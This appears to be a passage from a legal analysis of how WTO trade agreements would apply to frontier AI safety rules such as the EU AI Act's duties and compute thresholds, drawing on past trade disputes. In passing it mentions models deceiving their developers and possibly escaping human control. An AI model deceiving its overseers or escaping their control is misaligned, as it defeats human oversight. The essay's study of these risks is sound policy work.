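Indonesia brought its own case against the same EU rules, and WTO members adopted the panel's report on 24 February 2025, according to Climate Case Chart. The panel reached the same view of product characteristics as the report in Malaysia's case, in nearly the same words. It added that the TBT Agreement would miss many barriers if it covered only conditions for selling a product at all, since governments can also close off a valuable part of the market. It found that the EU's limits were technical regulations without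 addressing related processes. Two adopted reports now support the wider reading of "characteristics", but their wording is so similar that the second is weak as independent confirmation. The Appellate Body hasn't reviewed either report and currently can't.

### Applying this to frontier models

The AI Act's duties for developers of systemic-risk models differ a lot in how closely they relate to the model itself. No panel has examined these duties, so the table's entry for each one is a judgement, based on the assumption that the model is a product.

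| Duty | What it mainly governs | Is it a product characteristic or a related process? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce systemic risks | Partly the released model, such as its safeguards | Possibly a characteristic, but the Act sets no fixed level |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | How the developer examines the model | Possibly a related process, if the results decide what the developer may release |
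| Write technical documentation | Information about the model | Probably neither by itself |
| Protect the model from theft | The developer's computers, premises and staff | Probably neither |
| Report serious incidents | The developer's conduct after something goes wrong | Probably neither |
| Tell the Commission about crossing the compute threshold | The training run | Probably neither |

The duty to reduce risks is the best candidate. An EU rule that no model may give usable instructions for making a nerve agent would lay down a negative characteristic, rather like "contains no asbestos". The Act is vaguer than that, and the Code of Practice lets each developer set its own level of acceptable risk. In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body referred to "objectively definable" features, and it is hard to find one in a duty whose content varies from company to company. A future European standard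 with a fixed test and a pass mark would fit the definition much better if the law made it compulsory. A clearer safety rule may therefore be more open to challenge under the TBT Agreement.

Norway's idea about related processes would treat training rules differently from security rules. If a government ordered developers to remove detailed virology papers from their training data, compliance would affect what information the model could provide, so the process would be related to a characteristic of the model. An order to guard the weights would protect the public from a stolen copy without affecting the behaviour of the model that customers buy, so security rules look more like the conditions on the seal hunt.

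The palm oil rulings might offer another basis for covering training data. If a fuel's raw material is one of its characteristics, a model's training data may be one of the model's. The comparison is imperfect because palm oil physically becomes the fuel, while a model's weights result from a long calculation over the data. Still, the panel wrote of "inputs" as well as raw materials, which a complainant would surely point out.

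Computing power is also an input, but the argument is weaker for it. The EU identified biofuels by their crop and limited them for the same reason, whereas the AI Act uses its compute threshold to identify models and then imposes duties about other things. None of those duties requires anyone to use less computing power. The threshold therefore helps show that the rules apply to an identifiable group of products, but it does not supply the characteristic that the test also requires.

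The Code of Practice probably isn't a technical regulation on its own, because developers may show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In the palm oil cases, by contrast, the panels stressed that nobody could substitute different criteria.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit the definition of a technical regulation less well than the AI Act does. They are mandatory, but they mainly require developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, so a developer could satisfy both laws with almost any kind of model. Their full duties also depend on the company's revenue, which is no more a characteristic of the model than the hunter's identity is a characteristic of a sealskin glove. In a footnote to the seal ruling, the WTO Appellate Body suggested that a measure may not be a technical regulation if nobody could sensibly test or certify compliance with its requirements.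 An inspector can certify that a system keeps logs, but it is harder to see how one would certify a product based on how promptly its developer reports incidents.

### Which treaty do scholars and governments favour?

Soprana's reading of the Act and the EU's decision to notify its draft in 2021 both support the view that the TBT Agreement applies. The notice covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* infers from such notices that the governments sending them think the Agreement applies to their rules.

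A notice shows that a government either thought the agreement covered its rule or notified it as a precaution. Notifying an uncovered rule does little harm, but failing to notify a covered one can itself breach the agreement. A panel would examine the Act's text and design independently, as the judges did with the seal regime. The notice is even weaker evidence for frontier models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and legislators added one only later.

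The case for applying GATS alone is that most customers of the leading closed models use them over the internet and never hold a copy. Rules on a supplier's methods are also normal for services. Governments license doctors and accountants by their training and procedures because the quality of their work is hard to inspect afterwards. The long dispute about production methods therefore matters much less under GATS. But this argument does not cover the surgical robot, and it covers downloadable weights only if a download is a service.

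Soprana's *Compatibility of Emerging AI Regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) tests the Act's bans on certain AI systems against both treaties and finds that they could conflict with each. Applying both treaties seems the most realistic approach for the Act as a whole, since it regulates robots, files and online access together, but both need not apply to every sale or duty. GATS is the stronger candidate for internet access to a frontier model, and the TBT Agreement is the stronger candidate for a medical device. A careful complainant would plead both and let the panel decide which applies.

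Sekine argues that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI, which makes the EU's Act hard to assess under either treaty. The difficulties with chatbots and training rules support this criticism, but it would not help the EU much as a defence, because a panel cannot dismiss Canada's complaint on the ground that the treaties' categories are out of date. The panel would have to apply the words that governments agreed in 1994 and decide whether protecting model weights from theft is a "production method".

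## When would an AI safety rule break WTO law?

A government can win a case against its frontier AI rule even if the TBT Agreement covers the rule. The complaining country has to show that the rule discriminates against its products, which Article 2.1 forbids, or that it restricts trade more than its purpose requires, which Article 2.2 forbids. Governments have successfully defended some severe health rules. When they have lost, it has often been because they spared a domestic product that posed the same problem.

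### Rules that discriminate

Article 2.1 requires a government to give imported products "treatment no less favourable" than it gives to like products made at home or in any other country. A rule that openly set harsher tests for foreign models would fail almost at once. Most disputes are about rules that never mention nationality but fall mainly on foreigners. A panel then takes three steps. It decides:

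1. whether the imported and domestic products are alike;
2. whether the rule makes it harder for the imports, as a group, to compete;
3. whether that harm comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, applied even-handedly.

*US–Clove Cigarettes* went through all three. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young smokers but exempted menthol. American brands dominated the menthol market, while virtually all imported clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, which complained to the WTO.

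The WTO Appellate Body ruled in *United States* (2012) that whether two products are alike depends on how closely they compete. A government's reasons for a rule count only if they affect that competition. The Appellate Body therefore rejected the panel's view that the aim of reducing youth smoking should help decide whether clove and menthol cigarettes were alike. By the same test, two language models are probably alike if customers would readily swap one for the other, even if a regulator thinks one is more dangerous.

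A product's danger can affect whether it counts as "like" another product if the danger changes what the product is or who will buy it. In *EC–Asbestos*, the judges found that Canada had not shown its asbestos fibres to be like safer substitutes, partly because only the asbestos was known to cause cancer. An AI model that can guide someone through making a pathogen also differs from one that can't. But an office that wants a model to summarise contracts may not know or care about that difference, so it may not affect which model the office buys.

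For the second step, the judges compared Indonesian cigarettes with like American cigarettes. The United States wanted the judges to count menthol cigarettes from other countries too, but they refused. A European government therefore couldn't answer a Chinese complaint by showing that Canadian models do well under its rule.

The third step decided the case. Menthol masks the harshness of tobacco as clove does, so the exempted product had the feature that justified the ban. The United States said that banning menthol would leave millions of smokers with withdrawal symptoms and create a black market. The WTO Appellate Body replied that smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes. It accepted that a government may try to keep the costs of regulation down, as long as it does so without discriminating.

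The United States lost, but it did not have to let clove cigarettes back in. The judges said it could ban them if it did so consistently. The two governments settled, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States*, an entry in a legal database. Among other things, the United States promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars and cigarillos. Clove cigarettes remained illegal while menthol cigarettes stayed on sale.

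The rule in *US–Tuna II* was a problem because it was strict about one danger and lax about similar ones. Mexican boats mostly fished in the eastern tropical Pacific, where they caught tuna by chasing and encircling dolphins. The United States denied their catch the "dolphin-safe" label. But it demanded much less proof about tuna from other oceans, where other fishing methods also killed dolphins. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the United States had not matched its requirements to the risks in different places, and that this had hurt Mexico's industry.

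The United States responded by tightening the rules for tuna caught elsewhere, which took two attempts. After the first failed, an arbitrator allowed Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year. The case came before the WTO Appellate Body for a third time in 2017. USTR, the office that handles American trade disputes, said in its *Executive Summary of the U.S. Appellee Submission* (2017) that this time should be the last. The Appellate Body ruled for the United States in *United States* (2018), and members adopted the report on 11 January 2019, according to the WTO's *United States*.

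A rule for frontier models could fail in the same way. Suppose a government required strict tests for biological weapons risks on models that customers can download, most of them Chinese, but no tests on closed models, most of them domestic. The government could argue that nobody can recall a downloaded model. That would justify some difference in treatment, but it would not explain why a closed model that gives the same dangerous help needs no test at all.

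*US–COOL*, also decided in 2012, concerned a United States rule that shops label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies had to trace every animal, and the cheapest way to do that was to stop buying Canadian and Mexican ones. The labels were often vague or confusing, and much of the meat, including what restaurants served, needed no label. The Appellate Body found the record-keeping out of proportion to the information that reached consumers, and therefore concluded that the harm to imports did not come from a legitimate distinction. The WTO also ruled against an amended version of the rule. In December 2015 arbitrators authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year between them, and Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork that month.

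AI laws also require many records that customers never see. The comparison with meat labels is weaker for safety reports, because they are meant to inform regulators rather than customers. It would be stronger if a rule made developers trace the origin of every training document just to print a vague label, and foreign developers found the tracing harder.

### One compute threshold, four ways

Suppose the EU requires that before a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations goes on sale, an outside laboratory tests whether it can help with biological weapons. Assume that the models are products, that the rule is a technical regulation and that no international standard covers the test. Twenty competing models are on the European market: eight American, six Chinese and six European. Seven of the American models, five of the Chinese and one of the European exceed the threshold, and China complains.

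The models compete for the same customers, so they probably count as alike. The rule burdens five-sixths of China's models and one-sixth of Europe's, which is probably enough to show harm. The EU's defence would therefore depend on why it drew the line where it did.

On its own, the compute threshold is defensible. Models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable, a capable model is more likely to give dangerous help, and the European model above the threshold has to take the same test. China's best reply would be that the threshold is out of date. If a European model below it did as well on the biological weapons test as the Chinese models above it, the threshold would start to look like the menthol exemption. In Malaysia's palm oil case, the panel faulted the EU for failing to review in time the data it used to classify fuels, so a government that relies on a compute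 threshold would be wise to keep checking it. The AI Act has an advantage here because its threshold doesn't conclusively decide how models on either side are treated.

Now suppose the EU exempts companies with less than €500 million in yearly revenue. The one European model above the threshold belongs to a start-up that earns €200 million, while the five Chinese models belong to large groups. The exemption would spare the European model and none of the Chinese ones. That could lose the EU the case, because a start-up's model can help someone make a pathogen just as well as a large company's can. The EU could say that small firms can't afford the test, but it could pay for their tests instead of exempting them. A revenue floor would be easier to defend for duties that have less to do with the model's danger, such as paying a share of the regulator's running costs.

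An exemption for models trained on publicly funded European supercomputers would be harder still to defend. It would not mention nationality, but if only European developers can get time on those machines, only they would benefit in practice. The EU might argue that it already supervises such models closely. A panel would then ask why equally close supervision elsewhere didn't count.

| Version of the rule | Chinese models caught | European models caught | Is it vulnerable under Article 2.1? |
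|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Not very, while computing power is a fair guide to danger |
| Threshold with a €500 million revenue floor | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes, unless revenue affects the risk |
| Threshold with an exemption for users of European public supercomputers | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes, highly |
| Threshold for foreign models only | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes, on its face |

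Whether a revenue floor is suspect depends on which developers are above it. California and New York both use one, but their laws still cover the largest American developers and exempt small French or Canadian ones. A foreign government would therefore struggle to show that the floor shelters American industry. The same clause could be risky in an EU law if the developers above the floor were mostly foreign.

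If the EU lost a WTO case over the revenue floor, it could comply by abolishing the test or by making the start-up take it too. Article 2.1 allows either a stricter or a weaker rule, as long as foreign and domestic models get equal treatment.

### Rules that restrict trade too much

Article 2.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies even to a rule that treats products from all countries alike. The rule must have a legitimate objective. The treaty's list of these includes safety and national security and is open-ended. A panel then considers how much the rule contributes to its objective, how far it restricts trade, and how grave the consequences would be if the objective were not met. It usually also compares the rule with alternatives that the complaining country proposes. To show a breach, an alternative must be reasonably available, restrict trade less and contribute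 as much to the objective.

Complainants have found it hard to prove that a rule restricts trade more than necessary. Indonesia made this claim against the US ban on clove cigarettes, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012) explains why it failed. Indonesia did not show that the ban would make no material contribution to reducing youth smoking, or that a less restrictive measure would reduce it as much. The ban was still unlawful because it exempted menthol cigarettes.

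*Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* concerned a rule with no such exemption. Since 2012 Australia has required drab cigarette packs, with no logos and the brand name in a standard typeface. Four tobacco-exporting countries argued that Australia could reduce smoking in other ways, such as raising taxes or the minimum age for buying cigarettes. In 2018 the panel agreed that the rule restricted trade, since people who smoke less also buy fewer imported cigarettes. But it reasoned that a tax that cut smoking as much would cut imports as much, so the complainants had not shown that a tax would restrict trade less. The Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020, although it faulted some of the panel's reasoning about alternatives.

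An AI regulator would find that argument harder to make. Australia wanted people to buy less of the product, whereas a safety test is meant to stop only dangerous models. If a cheaper test caught the same models, it would restrict trade less and protect the public just as well. A complainant might propose that developers run the tests themselves while officials watch, or that the EU accept results from a competent laboratory abroad. The EU would need good reasons to think these checks would miss something.

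### Uncertain catastrophes

Frontier rules are also meant to prevent disasters that have never happened, and nobody can reliably estimate their probability. *EC–Asbestos* offers some support for regulating anyway. Canada argued that builders could use asbestos safely under controlled conditions and that France had not measured the remaining risk. The Appellate Body held that France could choose its own level of protection, didn't have to quantify the risk, and could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. It decided these points under GATT's health exception, but a panel would probably reason similarly under Article 2.2.

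Experts who fear an AI catastrophe could qualify as such a minority, if they are in the minority at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the concern is respectable, but not that a particular test would prevent such a catastrophe.

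The asbestos case is also a limited precedent, because scientists already knew that asbestos causes cancer and the argument was over whether people could handle it safely. For frontier AI, the evidence is stronger for some dangers than for others. A government could show a panel how a model had answered questions about growing a virus. It would have less evidence that a future model might escape human control, so the panel would have to rely more on expert judgement and on laboratory examples of models deceiving their developers.

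A panel must consider how bad the outcome could be, even when that is uncertain. In the second round of the meat labelling case, the panel said in 2014 that it could not determine how grave the consequences would be if the labels failed in their purpose. The Appellate Body ruled in 2015 that the panel still had to assess them. A possible pandemic should therefore count under Article 2.2, even if its probability is only a guess.

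Druzin and his co-authors argue that the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious danger, obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument would help a government explain its purpose, but it probably wouldn't decide a trade case. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over beef, the Appellate Body did not decide the principle's status in international law and held that it did not override the WTO's food safety rules.

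The burden of proof may help regulators more, because Article 2.2 requires the complaining country to prove that a rule goes too far. Uncertainty about the danger often makes that harder to prove. The government still needs good enough evidence to defend its rule. If it had only a general fear of powerful AI, it might not be able to explain why it chose a particular threshold or test.

### Tests and deadlines

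A government can set a sensible rule but test compliance with it too strictly. Article 5.1.2 forbids conformity assessment stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that a product meets its rules. Ko (2026), in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, traces the reasoning to a dispute over Russian certificates for railway equipment. No check can remove all risk, and the strictness of the check should depend on how much harm a non-compliant product could do. A government may therefore demand more for a medical device than for an ordinary toy. But if a supplier's own declaration would give the same confidence as an inspection, the government should accept the declaration.

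The AI Act already follows this approach to some extent. Providers of hiring tools will assess their own systems, while some biometric systems will need approval from an outside body. Ko, a South Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, sees more danger in how the EU treats AI systems that change after they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Regulators could demand more than they need for adequate confidence if they required a new assessment for every small update, but the original certificate would mean little if they ignored large ones. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned and the assessors examined in the original assessment, but a provider can't always predict how a system that keeps learning will change.

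Ko also objects to a power that lets outside assessors examine a trained model and its parameters. Developers guard these closely, and assessors may not be able to tell from millions of numbers why the system made a decision. The treaty requires governments to protect confidential information and to ask only for what an assessment needs. Inspecting a model's parameters after ordinary tests had failed to settle a safety question would be easier to defend under the treaty than demanding them from every developer at the start.

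Frontier tests could raise a simpler problem if a government had one approved laboratory and let domestic developers go first. Foreign developers might then wait months longer. The treaty requires governments to complete assessments as quickly as possible and to take foreign products in an order no less favourable than domestic ones.

A government can also break the treaty by enforcing a rule too soon after adopting it. The clove ban took effect three months after it became law, and the United States lost on this point as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, a complainant only has to show that the gap was shorter than six months, and the government must then justify it. There is an exception for urgent problems of safety or national security. A government that found a dangerous capability in a model due out next month could probably use this exception, but one that had been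 debating the same rule for two years might not be able to.

### Bans on AI services

GATS is the treaty more likely to apply to access to a model over the internet. Under GATS, a ban is riskier for the regulator than an even-handed test, because the Appellate Body treats a ban as a quota of zero. In *US–Gambling*, a US ban applied to companies in Antigua and Barbuda that took bets from Americans online. The United States had promised, apparently by accident, full market access for a category of recreational services that included gambling, so the ban broke that promise.

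The United States then argued that GATS allowed the ban because it was needed to protect public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The judges accepted these aims and found the ban necessary. They rejected the panel's view that the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua, since talks with an uncertain result are not a real alternative to a law. But the exception also forbids arbitrary discrimination, and another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The defence failed because the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to foreign and domestic companies.

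Antigua gained little from its victory. An arbitrator authorised retaliation worth $21 million a year, but the United States moved to withdraw its gambling commitment rather than open the market.

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and systems that infer employees' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons). In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana identifies potential conflicts between these bans and the two treaties but does not find that the EU has broken either. Soprana also argues that trade law can help to shape AI regulation.

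Sekine accepts that the Act could conflict with the EU's market access promises, but concludes that the EU can justify any conflict. Protecting fundamental rights could count as protecting public morals, and other parts of the Act protect health, privacy or safety. Necessity would be the hardest part to prove. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim and the rule's contribution to it against the restriction on trade, and consider less restrictive alternatives. Soprana's and Sekine's conclusions are compatible, because a ban can break a promise and still fall within an exception.

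Some of the EU's bans would be easier to defend than others. Its new ban on tools that make child sexual abuse material has an obvious moral purpose, and no lighter rule would achieve it. The ban on emotion recognition at work would be easier to challenge, because the EU could have required consent or human review instead. That ban's exception for medical and safety uses depends on what the system is for rather than who made it, which should help the EU avoid the mistake the United States made with horse racing.

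Finally, suppose the EU banned online access to the most powerful models because they might escape human control. If the ban broke a GATS commitment, the EU would have to make the case that it was necessary. Under Article 2.2, by contrast, the complainant has to show that a rule restricts trade more than necessary. Uncertainty about catastrophic risk would therefore hurt the regulator more in a case about a banned service than in one about a product.

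### Does trade law frighten regulators?

Critics of these cases worry that governments will weaken safety rules to avoid being sued. Howse and Levy, in *The TBT Panels*, found that the panels in the clove, tuna and meat labelling cases all significantly restricted national regulation. The Appellate Body then challenged the panel's reasoning in each case. No finding that a rule was more restrictive than necessary survived appeal in any of the three.

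Reassuringly, governments mostly kept their rules afterwards. France kept its asbestos ban and Australia its plain packs. The United States kept its ban on clove cigarettes and extended its dolphin protections. The exception was the meat labels, which Congress dropped after Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate. Those labels informed shoppers rather than preventing deaths, and the American meat industry had also opposed them, so a government would probably fight harder for a rule against biological weapons.

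But these are only the rules that governments were willing to defend. A rule that officials dropped because a trade lawyer warned them against it would never reach a panel. New Zealand said in 2013 that it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's plain tobacco packaging before putting its own into force, which it did in 2018. Britain, France and Ireland went ahead without waiting for the WTO. WTO law was only part of New Zealand's worry, because a tobacco company was also suing Australia under an investment treaty.

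Delay could matter more for AI than for tobacco. The tuna dispute took more than ten years, and a rule about frontier models would probably become obsolete several times in that period. A developer's home government might gain a lot from a complaint that only made regulators hesitate for a year. But because the Appellate Body is not functioning, the regulating government can also delay a final result by appealing, so it has less reason to give in early.

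The discrimination rule may also make some safety laws harder to pass. Indonesia argued that the menthol exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. Similarly, a European parliament might pass a frontier testing law only if it exempted local start-ups. Without the exemption, the law would be easier to defend at the WTO but might not get enough votes.

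## Does WTO law push countries towards common AI standards?

WTO law currently pushes countries towards common AI standards only weakly, because there appears to be no international standard for testing whether a frontier model is dangerous. If standards bodies agreed on one, the TBT Agreement would give governments two reasons to use it. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards, including those close to completion, "as a basis" for their technical regulations, unless the standards would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for the regulation's purpose. Under Article 2.5, regulations that follow such standards are presumed not to create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

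*International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) points out that the duty to use standards begins only when a government decides to issue a rule. GATS, which covers services, has much weaker wording on standards. When panels judge some of a government's rules, they must take account of the international standards it applies, but the wording doesn't require the government to apply any.

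### The sardine case

The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC–Sardines*. From 1990 the EU let companies sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards for two UN agencies, covered 21 species. The standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European fish but let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X could be a country, a region or the species. It therefore allowed a Peruvian exporter to print "Peruvian sardines" on a tin, but EU law forbade this.

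The WTO Appellate Body held in 2002 that the duty in Article 2.4 continues for as long as a rule is in force. It rejected the EU's argument that the article applies only when a government is drafting a rule, and so didn't cover an EU rule older than the treaty. If ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind ISO/IEC 42001, adopted a standard for frontier models in 2029, governments would therefore have to check their existing AI laws against it.

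The EU also argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. The judges found no such requirement in the treaty, and nobody had shown that Codex adopted this standard without consensus anyway. They also rejected the EU's claim that it had used the standard as a basis by reserving the plain name for the European fish, because a government can't choose one relevant part of a standard and leave out another. The judges did not fully define "basis", but they said it implies a very close relationship and that a rule can't be based on a standard it contradicts.

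The remaining question was whether the Codex standard was good enough for the EU's aims of protecting consumers, keeping the market transparent and ensuring fair competition. The panel had put the burden of proof on the EU. The Appellate Body reversed this, so Peru had to prove that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its rule and that the standard was both effective and appropriate. An effective standard can achieve the government's aims, and an appropriate one is suitable for them. The judges thought a complaining country could prove this, since it can demand an explanation of the rule and collect more information during the case.

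Peru had already done enough. The EU's defence depended on European shoppers taking "sardines" to mean only the European species, but the evidence, which included dictionaries, national regulations and a letter from a British consumer group, did not support that. Peru and the EU notified a settlement in July 2003, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*. The trade publication Just Food reported that the settlement let Peru's exporters use the word "sardines" together with the fish's scientific name.

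Canada could try the same argument against the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system, if that duty is part of a technical regulation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground, but the European standards bodies chose to write their own document. Canada would have to prove that 42001 is good enough for the EU's aims. That would be difficult, because 42001 lets each organisation set its own objectives for AI, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people. And if the European document only added requirements, it might not contradict 42001.

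### What a government gains by following a standard

The presumption in Article 2.5 covers only rules with an aim listed in the treaty. A rule against helping people make biological weapons would qualify. A rule meant only to stop hiring tools from discriminating might have a legitimate aim, but the list doesn't include fundamental rights.

The rule must also be "in accordance with" the standard, which is more demanding than using it as a basis. Da Fonseca Azevedo draws this from the panel report in *Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* and concludes that a government can't qualify for the presumption by adopting only a few parts of the standard. The AI Act might qualify, depending on how the EU uses international standards in practice.

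Even a rule that earned the presumption could still face a discrimination complaint under Article 2.1.

*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), an earlier paper by the same author, notes that the presumption also doesn't apply to conformity assessment. This could matter a lot for frontier models. A standard that told developers what a model must refuse to do could support the presumption, but one that only told laboratories how to test the model probably couldn't. The testing standard would come under Article 5.4, which requires governments to base their testing procedures on international guides but offers no presumption for doing so. Article 5.4 also lets a government depart from a guide that is inappropriate for reasons such as national security or human safety, if it explains why when asked.

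### What makes a standard international

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three bodies whose standards count. The TBT Agreement names none. In 2000 its committee, on which every WTO member sits, adopted six principles for bodies that write international standards. Locks summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Transparency: people outside the body can see its proposals and have time to comment.
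2. Openness: every WTO member may take part at every level of the work.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no country or supplier and seeks general agreement.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real regulatory and market needs and does not hold back innovation.
5. Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
6. Development: the body helps poorer countries take part and considers their constraints.

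In *US–Tuna II*, Mexico argued that the United States should have based its labels on the "dolphin-safe" definition from a regional conservation agreement. The panel accepted that definition as an international standard, even though few WTO members belonged to the agreement. Crowley and Howse argue in *Tuna–Dolphin II* that the panel did so because it believed the agreement had been open at one point in its history.

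The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that finding in 2012. It held that a standard is international only if the body that approves it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members at every stage of the standard's development. Countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, which would have been acceptable if any member that asked had received one automatically.

The judges were less strict on other points. Writing standards need not be a body's main job, and a single standard may be enough, provided that governments know or could expect that the body writes standards. The judges also treated the Six Principles, which the sardine panel had called only a "policy statement of preference", as an agreement among WTO members about what the treaty means. But they did not decide whether an international standard has to be based on consensus, so the answer in the sardine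 case may not be final.

### Which AI documents qualify?

No panel has applied these criteria to AI. The table gives the most likely answers.

| Document | Who can join the body behind it? | Is it an international standard? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards | National standards bodies from any country | Very probably |
| European harmonised standards | European standards bodies | No, they are regional, though they may copy ISO/IEC text |
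| EU Code of Practice | Nobody outside the EU as a member; outside experts drafted it for the Commission | No |
| Documents from NIST, the US standards agency | Nobody; it is part of the US government | No |
| Outputs of the network of AI safety institutes | Governments that the existing members accept | Probably not |

The safety institutes are the closest parallel to the dolphin agreement. Their network had ten founding members, not including China. If new members need an invitation, the network would fail the openness test unless invitations were automatic. It would also have to show that governments recognise its work as standard-setting, not just research.

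NIST or the institutes could offer a test method to ISO and IEC, whose members could adopt it as a standard. The method would then probably count as international even though a few governments had designed it. Until that happens, a government that copies the Code of Practice or NIST's voluntary risk framework cannot rely on Article 2.5.

### What the existing standards cover

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more, according to Da Fonseca Azevedo. They cover subjects including terminology, bias, transparency, risk management and testing. None appears to limit how much help a model may give with a weapon, or to set a test for whether a model can escape its developer's control.

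ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it governs how an organisation runs its work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify it. The standard doesn't require any particular test for dangerous capabilities and has no pass mark for models. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's model explained how to make nerve gas and the other's refused.

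Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same gap in ISO 27001, an older information security standard that covers how a company manages security rather than how its products behave. They add that AI is harder to certify than ordinary software, because a model may respond differently to prompts nobody tried during certification. A management standard is still useful for frontier safety, since a developer with no system for handling risks may not act on a worrying test result. But regulators would be wrong to accept the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

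The European standards are behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. The standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, so even a complete set would not provide a test for frontier models.

Committees have good reason not to rush to standardise such a test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers don't yet know how to make tests of dangerous capabilities valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

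### Would a common standard raise safety or hold it back?

In 2028, for example, ISO and IEC could publish a standard based on 500 questions about growing dangerous viruses. Any model that answered more than 60 per cent correctly would need special safeguards before release.

Governments could copy this standard into law, which would spread a minimum level of safety. Some developers would have to consider the standard even where governments had not done so. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks.

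In practice, though, governments would use Article 2.4 mostly against rules that are stricter than the standard. If one country set the cut-off at 80 per cent, it would arguably breach Article 2.4 by departing from the standard, but foreign developers would benefit from the laxer rule, so their governments would have little commercial reason to complain. If another country set a stricter cut-off of 40 per cent, developers would quickly ask their governments to object.

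The questions could also be a poor test. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The standard could therefore burden harmless models, and Article 2.5 would shield governments that copied it. Later models might also help with laboratory work in ways the questions didn't measure. Righetti prefers tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts.

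If the EU decided in 2030 to require such a trial, it would lose the presumption, but that alone would not make its rule unlawful. The complaining country would have to prove that the old questions still protected Europeans as well as the EU wanted. Mexico had a similar burden in the tuna case, and the panel found that it had not shown that the dolphin standard would meet American aims at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The burden of proof in *EC–Sardines* therefore puts a stricter regulator in a fairly strong position, especially if it has evidence that the standard misses something.

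Governments have often used this freedom to go further than an international standard. Wijkström and McDaniels describe an American rule on air transport of lithium batteries that was stricter than the standard of the UN's civil aviation agency. When other countries objected, the United States said that it wanted more protection against fires, and that the agency had overlooked scientific evidence and decided by vote instead of consensus. China gave a security reason for requiring mobile phones to support its own wireless standard as well as the international one. A government could use any of these arguments to defend a stricter AI test or to disguise protectionism.

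The stricter government would still face diplomatic pressure. Wijkström and McDaniels found that international standards came up in 129 of the 364 trade concerns raised in the TBT Committee up to November 2012. In about 90 per cent of those, one government questioned or challenged how another had used a standard. A large country can probably tolerate such criticism, but a smaller one might forgo a better test to avoid the argument.

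A weak test is therefore more likely to become entrenched through caution and delay than because a country loses a case. Officials may keep the test because it is legally safe, and revising an international standard can take years. The OECD had to update its definition of an "AI system" after five years, and a test of frontier models could become outdated much sooner. ISO and IEC could reduce this risk by standardising how laboratories run and report a test while leaving the pass mark to governments. That would make results easier to compare but would not create a common minimum level of safety.

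### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies send delegates to SC 42, many of them from companies. Large developers have the expertise the committee needs, but they also stand to gain from requirements they already meet. Wasi and colleagues warn that established firms can capture standards, tie them to their own tools or make compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Frontier developers might have another reason to take part, because a weak test with international status would help their governments argue against a stronger one.

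Governments also compete for influence. The United States chairs SC 42. Da Fonseca Azevedo, citing *The Economist*, reports that China wants to lead the world in AI technical standards by 2035 and has sought senior posts for its officials in international standards bodies. China has also put more effort into the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where it has more influence than in bodies led by companies. By 2024, the ITU had published over 100 AI standards and was developing another 120. China has also signed more than 100 standards agreements with individual countries, mostly poorer ones.

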